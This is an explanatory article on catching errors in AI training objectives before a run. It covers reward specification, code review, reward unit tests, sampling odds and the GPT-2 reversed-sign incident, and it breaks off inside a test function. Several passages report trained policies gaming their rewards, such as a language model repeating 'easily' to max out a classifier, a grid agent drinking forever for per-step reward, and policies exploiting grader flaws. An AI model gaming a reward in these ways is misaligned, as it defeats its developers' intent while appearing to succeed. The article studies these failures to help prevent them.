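# Catching errors in AI training objectives before a run: code review, reward tests, small trial runs and their limits

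## What an objective-coding error is and where it enters training

Developers train an AI model with a program that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower or raise another number called the training objective. Ordinary code computes this objective. An objective-coding error is a mistake in that code that makes the computed number differ from the one the developers intended. The program then trains the model towards the wrong thing, often without any error message.

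Teams try to catch such errors before a large run starts by writing down the objective, reviewing the code, testing the reward on chosen inputs and running small trials. They do this because large runs use a lot of computing time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, quotes a team that continued a single run for 21 days on 224 graphics processors (GPUs). Faults that surface late also waste a lot of GPU time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for validating training runs, cites a Microsoft platform on which failures during model evaluation made up 24% of 400 sampled program failures but used 81% of their GPU time.

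### Loss, reward, policy and grader

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised training, developers supply the correct continuation, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts it. The usual loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that count, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A token at p = 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at p = 0.9 contributes 0.11. A loss mask marks which tokens count, normally those in the reply, not the question.

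In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, produces its own answer rather than being given a continuation. A reward function scores the answer, and training adjusts the model to raise that score. One attempt and its reward make up an episode. The grader is whatever judges the answer and supplies all or part of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second model trained on people's choices between answers; Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grader is a program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it as extracting the final answer and comparing it with a reference, or running generated code against unit tests.

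Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a saved copy of the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty, including that a learned reward is valid only for text similar to what it was trained on. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent recipes leave the penalty out.

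### A running example

Suppose a team trains a language model to answer questions, with the total reward

R = c − 0.001 L − βk

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and L is the answer's length in tokens. The term k measures the policy's distance from the original model. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the policy gives the answer divided by the probability the original model gives it. For a single answer k can be negative, but its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

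Both penalties have counterparts in real training. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this same βk from their reward model's output, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, applies a linear length penalty in its final stage. With β = 0.05, four answers to one question might score as follows:

| Answer | c | L | k | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 600 | 4 | 0.20 |
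| C | 0 | 100 | 2 | −0.20 |
| D | 0 | 600 | 2 | −0.70 |

### From a question to a weight update

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement-learning runs on a few GPUs, describes one training step of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used in most of those runs. The code draws a batch of questions from the data. The policy generates a group of answers to each question, typically eight or sixteen, while the software records each token's probability as it is generated. The reward function then scores each finished answer.

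A score alone does not show whether an answer was good for that question, so the code subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage. The four answers above have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so their advantages are 1.36, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.36. The update will make A much more likely and D much less likely.

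For each token, the code computes the ratio of its current probability to the recorded one and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. A cap on the ratio, usually about 20% either side of its starting point, keeps any single batch from moving the policy too far. The software then computes the gradient of the resulting loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. In a run on many machines, each machine handles part of the work, and the machines combine their gradients over the network before the optimiser runs. Finally, the software copies the new weights to the engine that generates answers. If the copy fails, the next answers come from an outdated policy.

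Verma's version puts the KL penalty in the loss, while the running example puts it in the reward. Code that combines parts of both can mistakenly apply the penalty twice.

### Three kinds of error

A specification error is a mistake in the written objective. The code may follow the formula exactly and still train for something the developers do not want. In the running example, a correct answer scores below a wrong one with the same k whenever it is more than 1,000 tokens longer. On a hard question that takes 1,200 tokens of working, a ten-token wrong guess earns −0.01 and the correct answer earns −0.20. If the team wanted correctness to take priority over brevity, the coefficient 0.001 is too large for such questions.

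An implementation error occurs when the code does not compute what the formula states. Suppose a programmer measures L in characters instead of tokens, at about four characters to the token. The score of answer B, which is correct and 600 tokens long, drops from 0.20 to −1.60, while the score of the wrong answer C drops only to −0.50. Training now favours a brief wrong answer over a correct one of moderate length. The reversed reward sign that Ziegler and colleagues reported from one of their own runs was also an implementation error.

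In a wiring error, every function is correct but one receives the wrong input. Suppose the function for k takes two models, and the training script passes it the current policy twice. The ratio is then always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the KL penalty disappears. A unit test of the function still passes because the function is correct. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for checking training across many machines, found real cases of this type in NVIDIA's training libraries, where operations received input that was outdated, wrongly scaled or in the wrong layout. Another wiring error would be passing a grader the model's reasoning when the team meant to pass only the answer.

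Implementation and wiring errors are objective-coding errors in the strict sense. A specification error is a separate fault with similar symptoms. Comparing the code with the formula cannot reveal it, because the code matches the formula.

### Where errors enter the pipeline

Every stage between the data and the new weights can go wrong. The table gives one fault for each stage, most of them from real training runs. The reward and environment rows come from *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which planted faults in small simulated tasks, including a grid with large and small treasures. The grader row is an invented example.

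| Stage | Fault | Consequence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Training used a public prompt set without a validity filter (*Rufus-Air*) | Other abilities, coding among them, got noticeably worse | Specification |
| Loss | The loss mask omitted the token that ends a reply (Wen and colleagues) | The model received no training to stop | Implementation |
| Reward | The code clipped all rewards to a narrow range | Large and small treasures became worth the same | Implementation |
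| Grader | The program takes the first number in an answer, not the last | Correct answers with intermediate results score 0 | Implementation |
| Environment | The large treasure paid 1.5 where it should have paid 10 | Staying near small treasures became the better course | Specification |
| Optimiser | Weights in a 16-bit format lost small updates (Wen and colleagues) | 92% of sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their value | Implementation |
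| Communication | Machines summed a gradient that they had already summed (Wen and colleagues) | Some weights received eight times their gradient | Wiring |

The kinds of error are not specific to particular stages. For example, a data filter can contain a coding slip, and a grader can receive the reference answer to another question. Optimiser and communication faults are a special case because they do not change the objective's value but corrupt how the training program uses it. The weights still change as if the objective were different, so a team has to look for these faults as well.

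Many training errors occur outside the model itself. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) reviewed 18 published silent training errors and judged that a tool that tests a model on one batch of data before training could catch only 3 of them.

### Why these errors are silent

Programmers usually find a crash quickly because the program stops, but a silent error raises no exception and leaves plausible training curves. The optimiser still uses the gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that improves the computed number, and no part of the procedure checks whether that number matches what the developers intended. A falling loss or a rising reward therefore shows that optimisation is working on some number, which may be the wrong one.

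Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a framework loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for training and swapped the rows and columns of one weight matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so no check of their dimensions failed. The loss started at 17.08, against 1.48 for a correct load, and then fell as usual. The run passed the system's own test of whole runs, which checked whether training was stable but not whether the loss was sensible. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss could have spotted the fault at the first step.

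They found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of the problems were silent. Comparing individual parts of the training with a trusted reference was the first check to expose 29 of the silent problems. Watching whole runs was the first to expose 21 problems, only one of them silent. The models were newly released, which is when support for them is least mature, so the counts do not show how often problems occur in mature code. They also include only problems the checks could find.

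A rising reward curve can hide mistakes that don't affect the reward. *Reward Blindness* (2026) studies models that write database queries and earn reward according to the result of running the query. In a simulation with two types of mistake, one type never changed the result. After 2,000 training steps, that type still occurred at its initial rate of 0.20, while the visible type had fallen to 0.004. The simulated policy consisted only of the two error probabilities, so the figures don't apply to a real model, but the mechanism does. Reward rises because the visible mistakes become rarer, so the rise is not evidence that the other mistakes have too.

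A flat reward curve is also ambiguous. Verma's first run held a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps while the loss moved. The task was too hard for the model, so every answer in a group scored the same and all advantages were zero. A broken grader that always returned 0 would have produced the same reward curve.

Objective-coding errors are hard to detect automatically because there is no general test for correctness. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes this problem in the libraries that training code relies on, where the correct result depends on the function, its input and the context of the call. A check needs an expected result to compare against, such as a value worked out by hand or the output of a second implementation.

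*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors have a negligible effect on training and that others help. *Checking the Checkers*, which compares many studies of faulty graders, concludes that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. A low error rate on a sample of answers is therefore weak reassurance by itself.

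### The chance of finding a fault by looking

Most checks come down to looking at a limited number of cases: episodes, test inputs or training steps. Suppose a fault is present in a share p of cases, and a reviewer examines n cases drawn independently. A single case is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore

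1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in one case in a hundred, checking 100 random cases gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and checking 299 gives a 95% chance. If it appears in one case in a thousand, checking 100 gives less than a 10% chance, and reaching 95% takes 2,995. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears with probability p takes about 3/p checks. Even 300 clean episodes do not rule out a fault that appears in one episode in a hundred.

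The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only with probability q, pq replaces p. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the 299 looks give a 78% chance of catching the fault.

The assumption that episodes are independent is harder to meet, because training software generates answers in groups and a fault may depend on the question. If 320 episodes consist of 16 answers to each of 20 questions, and a fault affects every answer to 1% of questions, the formula with n = 320 gives a 96% chance of seeing the fault. But the reviewer has only 20 independent chances to see it, so the true figure is 18%. Gwardys had the same problem when measuring how many planted bugs a tool detects. Bugs planted in the same model are not independent trials, so the analysis resampled whole models, each with all its bugs. Similarly, a second reviewer adds little if both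 reviewers misunderstand the formula in the same way.

Some faults cannot appear under the conditions of the check (p = 0), so more looks under those conditions will not find them. The eightfold gradient in the table above came from summing across the eight GPUs that shared each layer, so a test on one GPU would not show it. Wen and colleagues also list nine problems that depended on sequence length, including one in which a run ran out of memory on data whose longest sequence had 67,877 tokens. A reviewer with a fixed number of looks does better to vary the questions, sequence lengths and machine settings than to repeat looks under the same conditions.

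The rate p can also change during the run. If answers that exploit a flaw in the grader get higher reward, training makes them more common, so p can be close to zero in the first hundred steps and large by the end. Early checks measure only the starting rate.

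## Writing down the objective and reviewing the code against it

A written objective gives a reviewer something to compare the code with. Without one, the reviewer has to infer what the team intended from the code, and a mistake can look like an unusual design choice. The document can be short, but it has to specify every detail that two careful programmers might implement differently.

### A specification that a reviewer can check

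The formula R = c − 0.001 L − βk is ambiguous in several ways. L may or may not include the model's reasoning, k may be a sum or an average over tokens, and it is unclear whether the software should raise or lower R. A usable specification adds a sign convention, the unit and range of each term, the inputs that the reward code may read, and pairs of outcomes ranked in the intended order.

The sign convention matters because reward and loss run in opposite directions. Training should raise R, but most optimisers lower whatever number they receive, so the code has to multiply by −1 somewhere. The specification names that place and rules out any other. It also fixes whether each penalty function returns a positive amount for the caller to subtract or a negative amount for the caller to add. For the running example, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, the entries might be:

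| Term | Unit and range | Use in the code | Permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 or 1 | Added | Final answer, reference answer |
| L | Tokens, from 1 to 2,000, reasoning included | Positive, multiplied by 0.001, subtracted | The policy's own token sequence |
| k | Natural logarithm of a probability ratio, summed over tokens; either sign, no fixed bounds | Multiplied by β = 0.05, subtracted | Probabilities from the current policy and from the saved original model |

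The last column makes wiring errors easier to see, because a script that passes the wrong model or text to a function won't match the entry there.

Terms in different units are hard to weigh against each other. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every term in a single unit, which for driving could be money. In the running example, the natural unit is one correct answer. At the chosen weights, the penalty for 1,000 tokens cancels the reward for one correct answer, as does the penalty for a k of 20. A reviewer who would not question a weight of "0.001" may well question whether 1,000 tokens should cancel a correct answer.

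The team next checks the formula against pairs of outcomes. The team wants answer A ranked above B, B above C and C above D, and the formula gives that order. Suppose the team adds the earlier hard question and wants its 1,200-token correct answer ranked above its ten-token wrong guess. The formula ranks the guess higher, so the formula fails this check before anyone has written any code.

With a 2,000-token limit, a correct answer always outscores a wrong one with the same k only if the length coefficient is about 0.0005 or less. At 0.0004, the correct answer scores 0.52 and the guess −0.004. Even then, the largest possible length gap cancels 0.80 of the one point earned for correctness, and a difference of 4 in k cancels the rest. Because the pair failed, the team must either lower the coefficient, keep it at 0.001 and limit answers to 1,000 tokens, or decide that some correct answers are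 too long to be worth having.

These pairs later become automatic tests, whose reliability depends on the judgments behind them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's preferences over outcomes with a reward function's ranking of them. The paper warns that the metric can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really believe.

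People also state preferences with particular cases in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers check a reward against the training situations they can think of, and that optimising the same reward in a new situation may produce behaviour nobody wanted. The paper treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the context of those situations. A specification should therefore record the situations its designers considered. Suppose the designers in the running example had short arithmetic questions in mind, and a later change adds long proofs to the data. A reviewer can then tell from the specification that nobody chose the length coefficient for proofs.

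### Eight sanity checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of scrutiny into eight checks, seven of which need no training run. The other examines the habits of a trained policy. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table is flawed, while failing one of the others is a warning sign.

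| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Payment for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that pays under the reward but that people would refuse | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
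| Learnable loophole | A bad habit of the trained policy that earns extra reward | No catastrophic case; one policy clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms for one outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until training goes well | All 8 teams that described their process |
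| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, stopping conditions or time step | 9 of 10 publications |

Reward shaping means adding hints to the reward so that the policy learns faster. One of the driving rewards penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Safe shaping methods keep the hints separate from the true reward, but none of the 8 closely studied papers that used shaping described such a separation. The length penalty in the running example measures an outcome if long answers take up users' time, but it is shaping if the team added it only to make training faster.

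For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The totals could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those the crash scored higher, a fault that anyone could have found by hand.

The risk check extends the comparison to gambles. Let G stand for the total reward of a trip. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which attempting the trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

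G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a success scores 10, a crash scores −5 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking then score equally when p, the chance of success, is 1/3, so driving scores at least as well as parking if there are no more than two crashes for every completed trip. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over parking at a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

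One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a team can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as driving improves. The true reward then stays fixed, and the temporary reduction in the penalty counts as reward shaping.

The same calculation applies to the running example. A 600-token attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.60 on average, while a ten-token wrong guess earns −0.01. The two are equal at p = 0.59, so a policy with an even chance of solving the question earns more on average by giving up and making a short guess. With a length coefficient of 0.0004, the threshold drops to 0.24. Ranking answers A to D would not have revealed this, because all four are finished answers and the ranking leaves out the chance that an attempt fails.

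### Experts also write faulty rewards

The driving papers show how common faulty rewards are in one field, but not how their designers arrived at them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent has to eat as often as possible in 200 steps, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

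Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it performed the task as well as the best policy under the true score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A reviewer who tested only the adjacent layout would have approved at least 11 rewards that fail in the opposite layout.

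Most of the experts had set the reward values by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. An agent can collect up to 60 points this way by standing at the water and drinking forever, and this was the best policy under that participant's four reward values. The 0.3 seems harmless when the values are read only as a ranking, so a reviewer should compare totals over whole episodes, especially when an agent receives reward at many steps.

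Trial and error caused another problem. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the results they produced, then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked them again. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a reward tuned in small trials may perform badly when the settings change for the main run. The participants were mostly students and the task was a toy, so the exact rates won't carry over to language models. But each reward consisted of only four numbers, which are far easier to get right than a real training objective.

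Language models that write reward code make similar mistakes. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 robot manipulation tasks. Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% gave high scores to policies that failed the task. The figures for URDP were 12.6% and 4.7%. The paper promotes a competing method, so its figures for Eureka and URDP warrant some caution.

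### A formula without its minus sign

Sometimes the written formula itself contains the mistake. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. The conference version of the paper gives the loss as

loss = E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))]

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the person preferred, and y₀ is the other one (the paper's indices are slightly more general). r is the reward model's score, and E is an average over the dataset. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the person prefers y₁.

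If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and its logarithm is −0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, σ is 0.12 and the logarithm is −2.13. Training lowers the loss, so it would push the model towards −2.13, where the rejected summary gets the higher score. The correct loss has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so the two values become 0.13 and 2.13.

The paper's diagram also omits the sign, so a reader comparing it with the text would not find the mistake. The team's code must have optimized in the right direction, since people preferred the summaries of its smaller trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues posted a revised version in February 2022, and readers report that it includes the minus sign. Two months later, *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) still printed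 the formula without it.

A programmer who copied the printed formula and minimised the result would train a reward model that favours bad summaries. A reviewer who compared the code with the paper line by line would miss the error because the two would match. The formula would be correct as a quantity to maximise, so stating whether to minimise or maximise it would have exposed the conflict. An example pair in the specification would also have exposed it, by requiring the loss to be lower when the preferred summary has the higher score.

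### What a reviewer should trace

Reviewers usually look at a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds or removes. For training code it is safer to start from the specification and follow one worked case through the program until it reaches the optimiser. With answer B from the running example, which should score 0.20, the reviewer would ask:

- whether the grader receives only the final answer or the reasoning too
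- which function counts L, and in what unit
- which two models supply the probabilities for k
- how many times the value changes sign on its way to the optimiser
- what the code divides by (answers, tokens or machines)
- what score an answer gets if it hits the length limit or the grader fails
- whether a configuration file overrides β or another constant

Reviewers can answer few of these questions from a diff alone, because the relevant convention is often in a file that the change does not touch. Suppose the length penalty function returns 0.001 L and the training script subtracts it. A programmer thinks a penalty should be negative and changes the function to return −0.001 L. The one changed line looks sensible in the diff, but the script still subtracts the penalty, so the reward now rises with length. Answer B goes from 0.20 to 1.40 and overtakes A, at 1.10. The long wrong answer D,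 at 0.50, also overtakes the short wrong answer C, at 0.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the argument list of one function can affect the arithmetic in another file. According to the *Transformers documentation*, if a custom loss function for the company's training program, Trainer, includes an argument named num_items_in_batch, Trainer scales the loss by the number of tokens the model has to predict. Otherwise, Trainer divides the loss by the number of smaller batches. A contributor to the fine-tuning library Unsloth, mmathew23, described a related fault in which a setting in the code of certain models made Trainer scale down a loss that Unsloth had already scaled. Someone who read only one of the files could have found the division there reasonable.

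### An averaging error that lasted until 2024

The best-known fault of this type involved gradient accumulation, which allows training with large batches on limited memory. The software splits a batch into smaller ones, computes a gradient for each and adds up the gradients before it changes the weights. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) explains that programmers assumed four batches of 8 would give exactly the same result as one batch of 32.

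The usual loss is an average over tokens, so averaging the losses of several small batches gives the wrong result when the batches contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens that count toward the loss, with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 900, with an average loss of 2.0. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.9, but code that averages each batch first and then averages the two results gets 1.5. Each token in the short batch carries nine times the weight of a token in the long one, so the model trains on an objective that favours short texts. This is an implementation error, because users intended an average over all the tokens.

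Unsloth published the diagnosis in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the fault affected Trainer and credited the user bnjmn_marie with the initial report. The default loss functions were in each model's code and the accumulation was in Trainer, so neither part looked wrong by itself. People had noticed that the loss curves did not match. According to Unsloth, a popular explanation was rounding error, although researchers had seen the same mismatch after switching to more precise arithmetic.

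At least one reader had questioned the right piece of code. In an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user who had spent a day and a half on the problem asked whether the averaging was wrong. Someone replied that the usual loss is already an average and mostly independent of batch size, so averaging again was the natural extension. This plausible justification holds for batches with equal numbers of tokens, but the thread had no worked example with unequal numbers to contradict it.

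The repair still had a counting error. Trainer's count could include the first token of a sequence, which is never a target because no text comes before it. A 2026 change to the library, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, corrected this. For a sequence of 500 tokens, the miscount is only 0.2%. The change lists Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, as co-author, and its description attributes several improvements to review. The new version looks up the actual loss function instead of matching names, which covers a model the earlier version missed, and includes unit tests.

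### How much attention code review gets

The accumulation error stayed in public code for a long time despite the code's many readers, which suggests that the number of readers matters less than what each of them checks. Besides finding defects, code review helps colleagues learn the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI tools. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

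By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
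| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes merged without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and the total number of changes also grew a lot, which implies roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

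He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become more common relative to new features in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. This is weak reassurance about objective-coding errors, because developers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, and a silent error causes no visible failure. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it measures the amount of review but not the share of faults that reviewers found.

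### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer can read every change, including the one-third of changes that no person at this company looked at. A team can also have it follow a value through every file for each change, which few people have time to do. AI reviewers also notice things that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Reviewing code differs from reviewing papers, but both require comparing claims with evidence. The evaluation of automated code reviewers is only just beginning, according to He and colleagues.

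The other 18.2% of those points were wrong. False alarms become a serious problem when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes to reward code contain an objective-coding error, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 107 alarms, of which 8 are real. A programmer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one too. Programmers can judge an alarm more quickly if it comes with a worked example, such as an answer whose score contradicts the specification.

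Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. In the study of paper reviews, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but only 46.3% of its specific criticisms. So a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a person would. These figures measure overlap in what reviewers raise. Overlap in what they miss may differ, but it would be optimistic to assume that the misses are independent.

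If a language model writes a reward model's loss from a formula that is missing its minus sign, and a second model checks the code against the same formula, both can do their work correctly and still leave the error in place. The reviewer most needs an expected result that comes from neither the code nor the formula, such as a pair of outcomes that someone has ranked by hand. Giving the AI reviewer such pairs, and withholding the author's explanation of the change, should reduce the overlap between the errors the two models miss, though nobody in these studies tested that arrangement on training code.

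He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage. On present evidence, AI review is a reasonable replacement for an approval that nobody had time to think about, but a poor one for a person working through an example in the few files that compute the reward, the loss mask and the denominators. These files are a small part of a training system, so a team can have someone read every change to them, even when AI writes most of the code.

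## Testing a reward function for sign, scale and timing

In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People picked the happiest of four continuations, and their choices trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues report that in one run a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, had flipped the sign of the reward. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

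Running the code on a few hand-picked cases takes seconds and finds a reversed sign more reliably than tracing the sign through several files.

### Why the policy wrote fluent text

Reversing a reward usually ruins the text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's blog post about the work, calls this bug remarkable because the output was "maximally bad" instead of gibberish. The post and the paper give the same explanation, which is that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Neither shows the code. Their account makes most sense if the number that training raised was

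−r − βk

where r is the reward model's score and k is the log-ratio from the running example. Reversing the whole intended formula, r − βk, would give −r + βk, which pays the policy for moving away from the original model. On this reading, a second flip turned the payment back into a penalty and left only r reversed.

The best policy under each formula shows why this matters. Let ρ(y) be the original model's probability of writing text y, and π(y) the policy's. Since k = log(π(y)/ρ(y)), the intended objective equals

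r − βk = −β log[ π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

Averaged over the policy's own texts, the right-hand side is a constant minus β times a KL divergence, the one between π and a distribution proportional to ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β). That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Replacing r with −r makes the factor grow as the reward falls, but ρ(y) stays in the formula, so strings of words that the original model would almost never write remain rare. The result is readable text with the lowest reward available.

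Suppose there are three possible continuations and β = 0.5:

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Best policy under r − βk | Best policy under −r − βk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 60% | 1 | 92% | 2% |
| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 8% | 9% |
| Explicit | 1% | −3 | 0.0005% | 90% |

In the last column, the explicit continuation has a weight of 0.01 × e⁶ = 4.03, while the other two have weights of 0.08 and 0.39. It therefore makes up about 90% of the output, up from 1% in the original model.

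By the same algebra, the objective −r + βk equals β times the distance from the intended best policy, minus a constant, so training moves the policy as far from the intended one as it can. The highest-scoring policy under this objective puts all its probability on the text with the smallest ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β). For instance, the example could include a fourth continuation, a random string with an original probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 0. A policy that always writes the random string scores 0.5 × 27.6 = 13.8, compared with 3 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 5.3 for one that always writes the explicit continuation.

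The real task allowed far more nonsense outputs. Continuations were 24 tokens long, with 50,257 possible tokens at each position, so at least one sequence must have a probability of e^(−259) or less under the original model. With the penalty's sign reversed and β = 0.5, always writing that sequence would earn a bonus of about 130. The team had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, so no plausible difference in reward could offset that bonus. Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted β automatically in their sentiment runs, raising it when the policy drifted too far from the original model. With the sign reversed, that rule would have increased the bonus for drifting by up to 2% at each adjustment.

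They also tested training with no KL penalty, using a classifier of product reviews as a stand-in for human judgment. The policy reached an average score of 8.0, equivalent to 99.97% positive on the classifier, by writing "easily easily easily" and similar strings whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text readable, so a correct penalty combined with a reversed reward produced readable text of the kind the reward was meant to discourage most.

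The sign can also go wrong before any of this code runs. Like the 2020 summarisation paper, the 2019 paper omits the minus sign from its printed reward model loss, so a team that copied that formula could train a reversed reward model even if all its later code was correct.

### Tests that call the reward function

The running example's reward function is a few lines of Python. The helper `score` supplies two log-probabilities that differ by k, so a test can set k directly.

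```python
def reward(correct, length, logp_policy, logp_original):
    k = logp_policy - logp_original
    return correct - 0.001 * length - 0.05 * k

def score(c, L, k):
    return reward(c, L, k - 50.0, -50.0)
```

The simplest test compares the function's output with values worked out by hand. An `assert` line stops the test if its condition is false, and a small tolerance in the comparison allows for rounding.

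```python
def test_known_answers():
    assert abs(score(1, 200, 2) - 0.70) < 1e-9    # A
    assert abs(score(1, 600, 4) - 0.20) < 1e-9    # B
    assert abs(score(0, 100, 2) + 0.20) < 1e-9    # C
    assert abs(score(0, 600, 2) + 0.70) < 1e-9    # D
```

This test is strict, but someone has to update its expected values whenever a coefficient changes. They have to calculate the new values from the written formula. Copying the new code's output is quicker, but the test would then pass even if the code were wrong.

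**Intended order.** The ranked pairs from the specification make a second test, which survives most changes to the coefficients.

```python
def test_intended_order():
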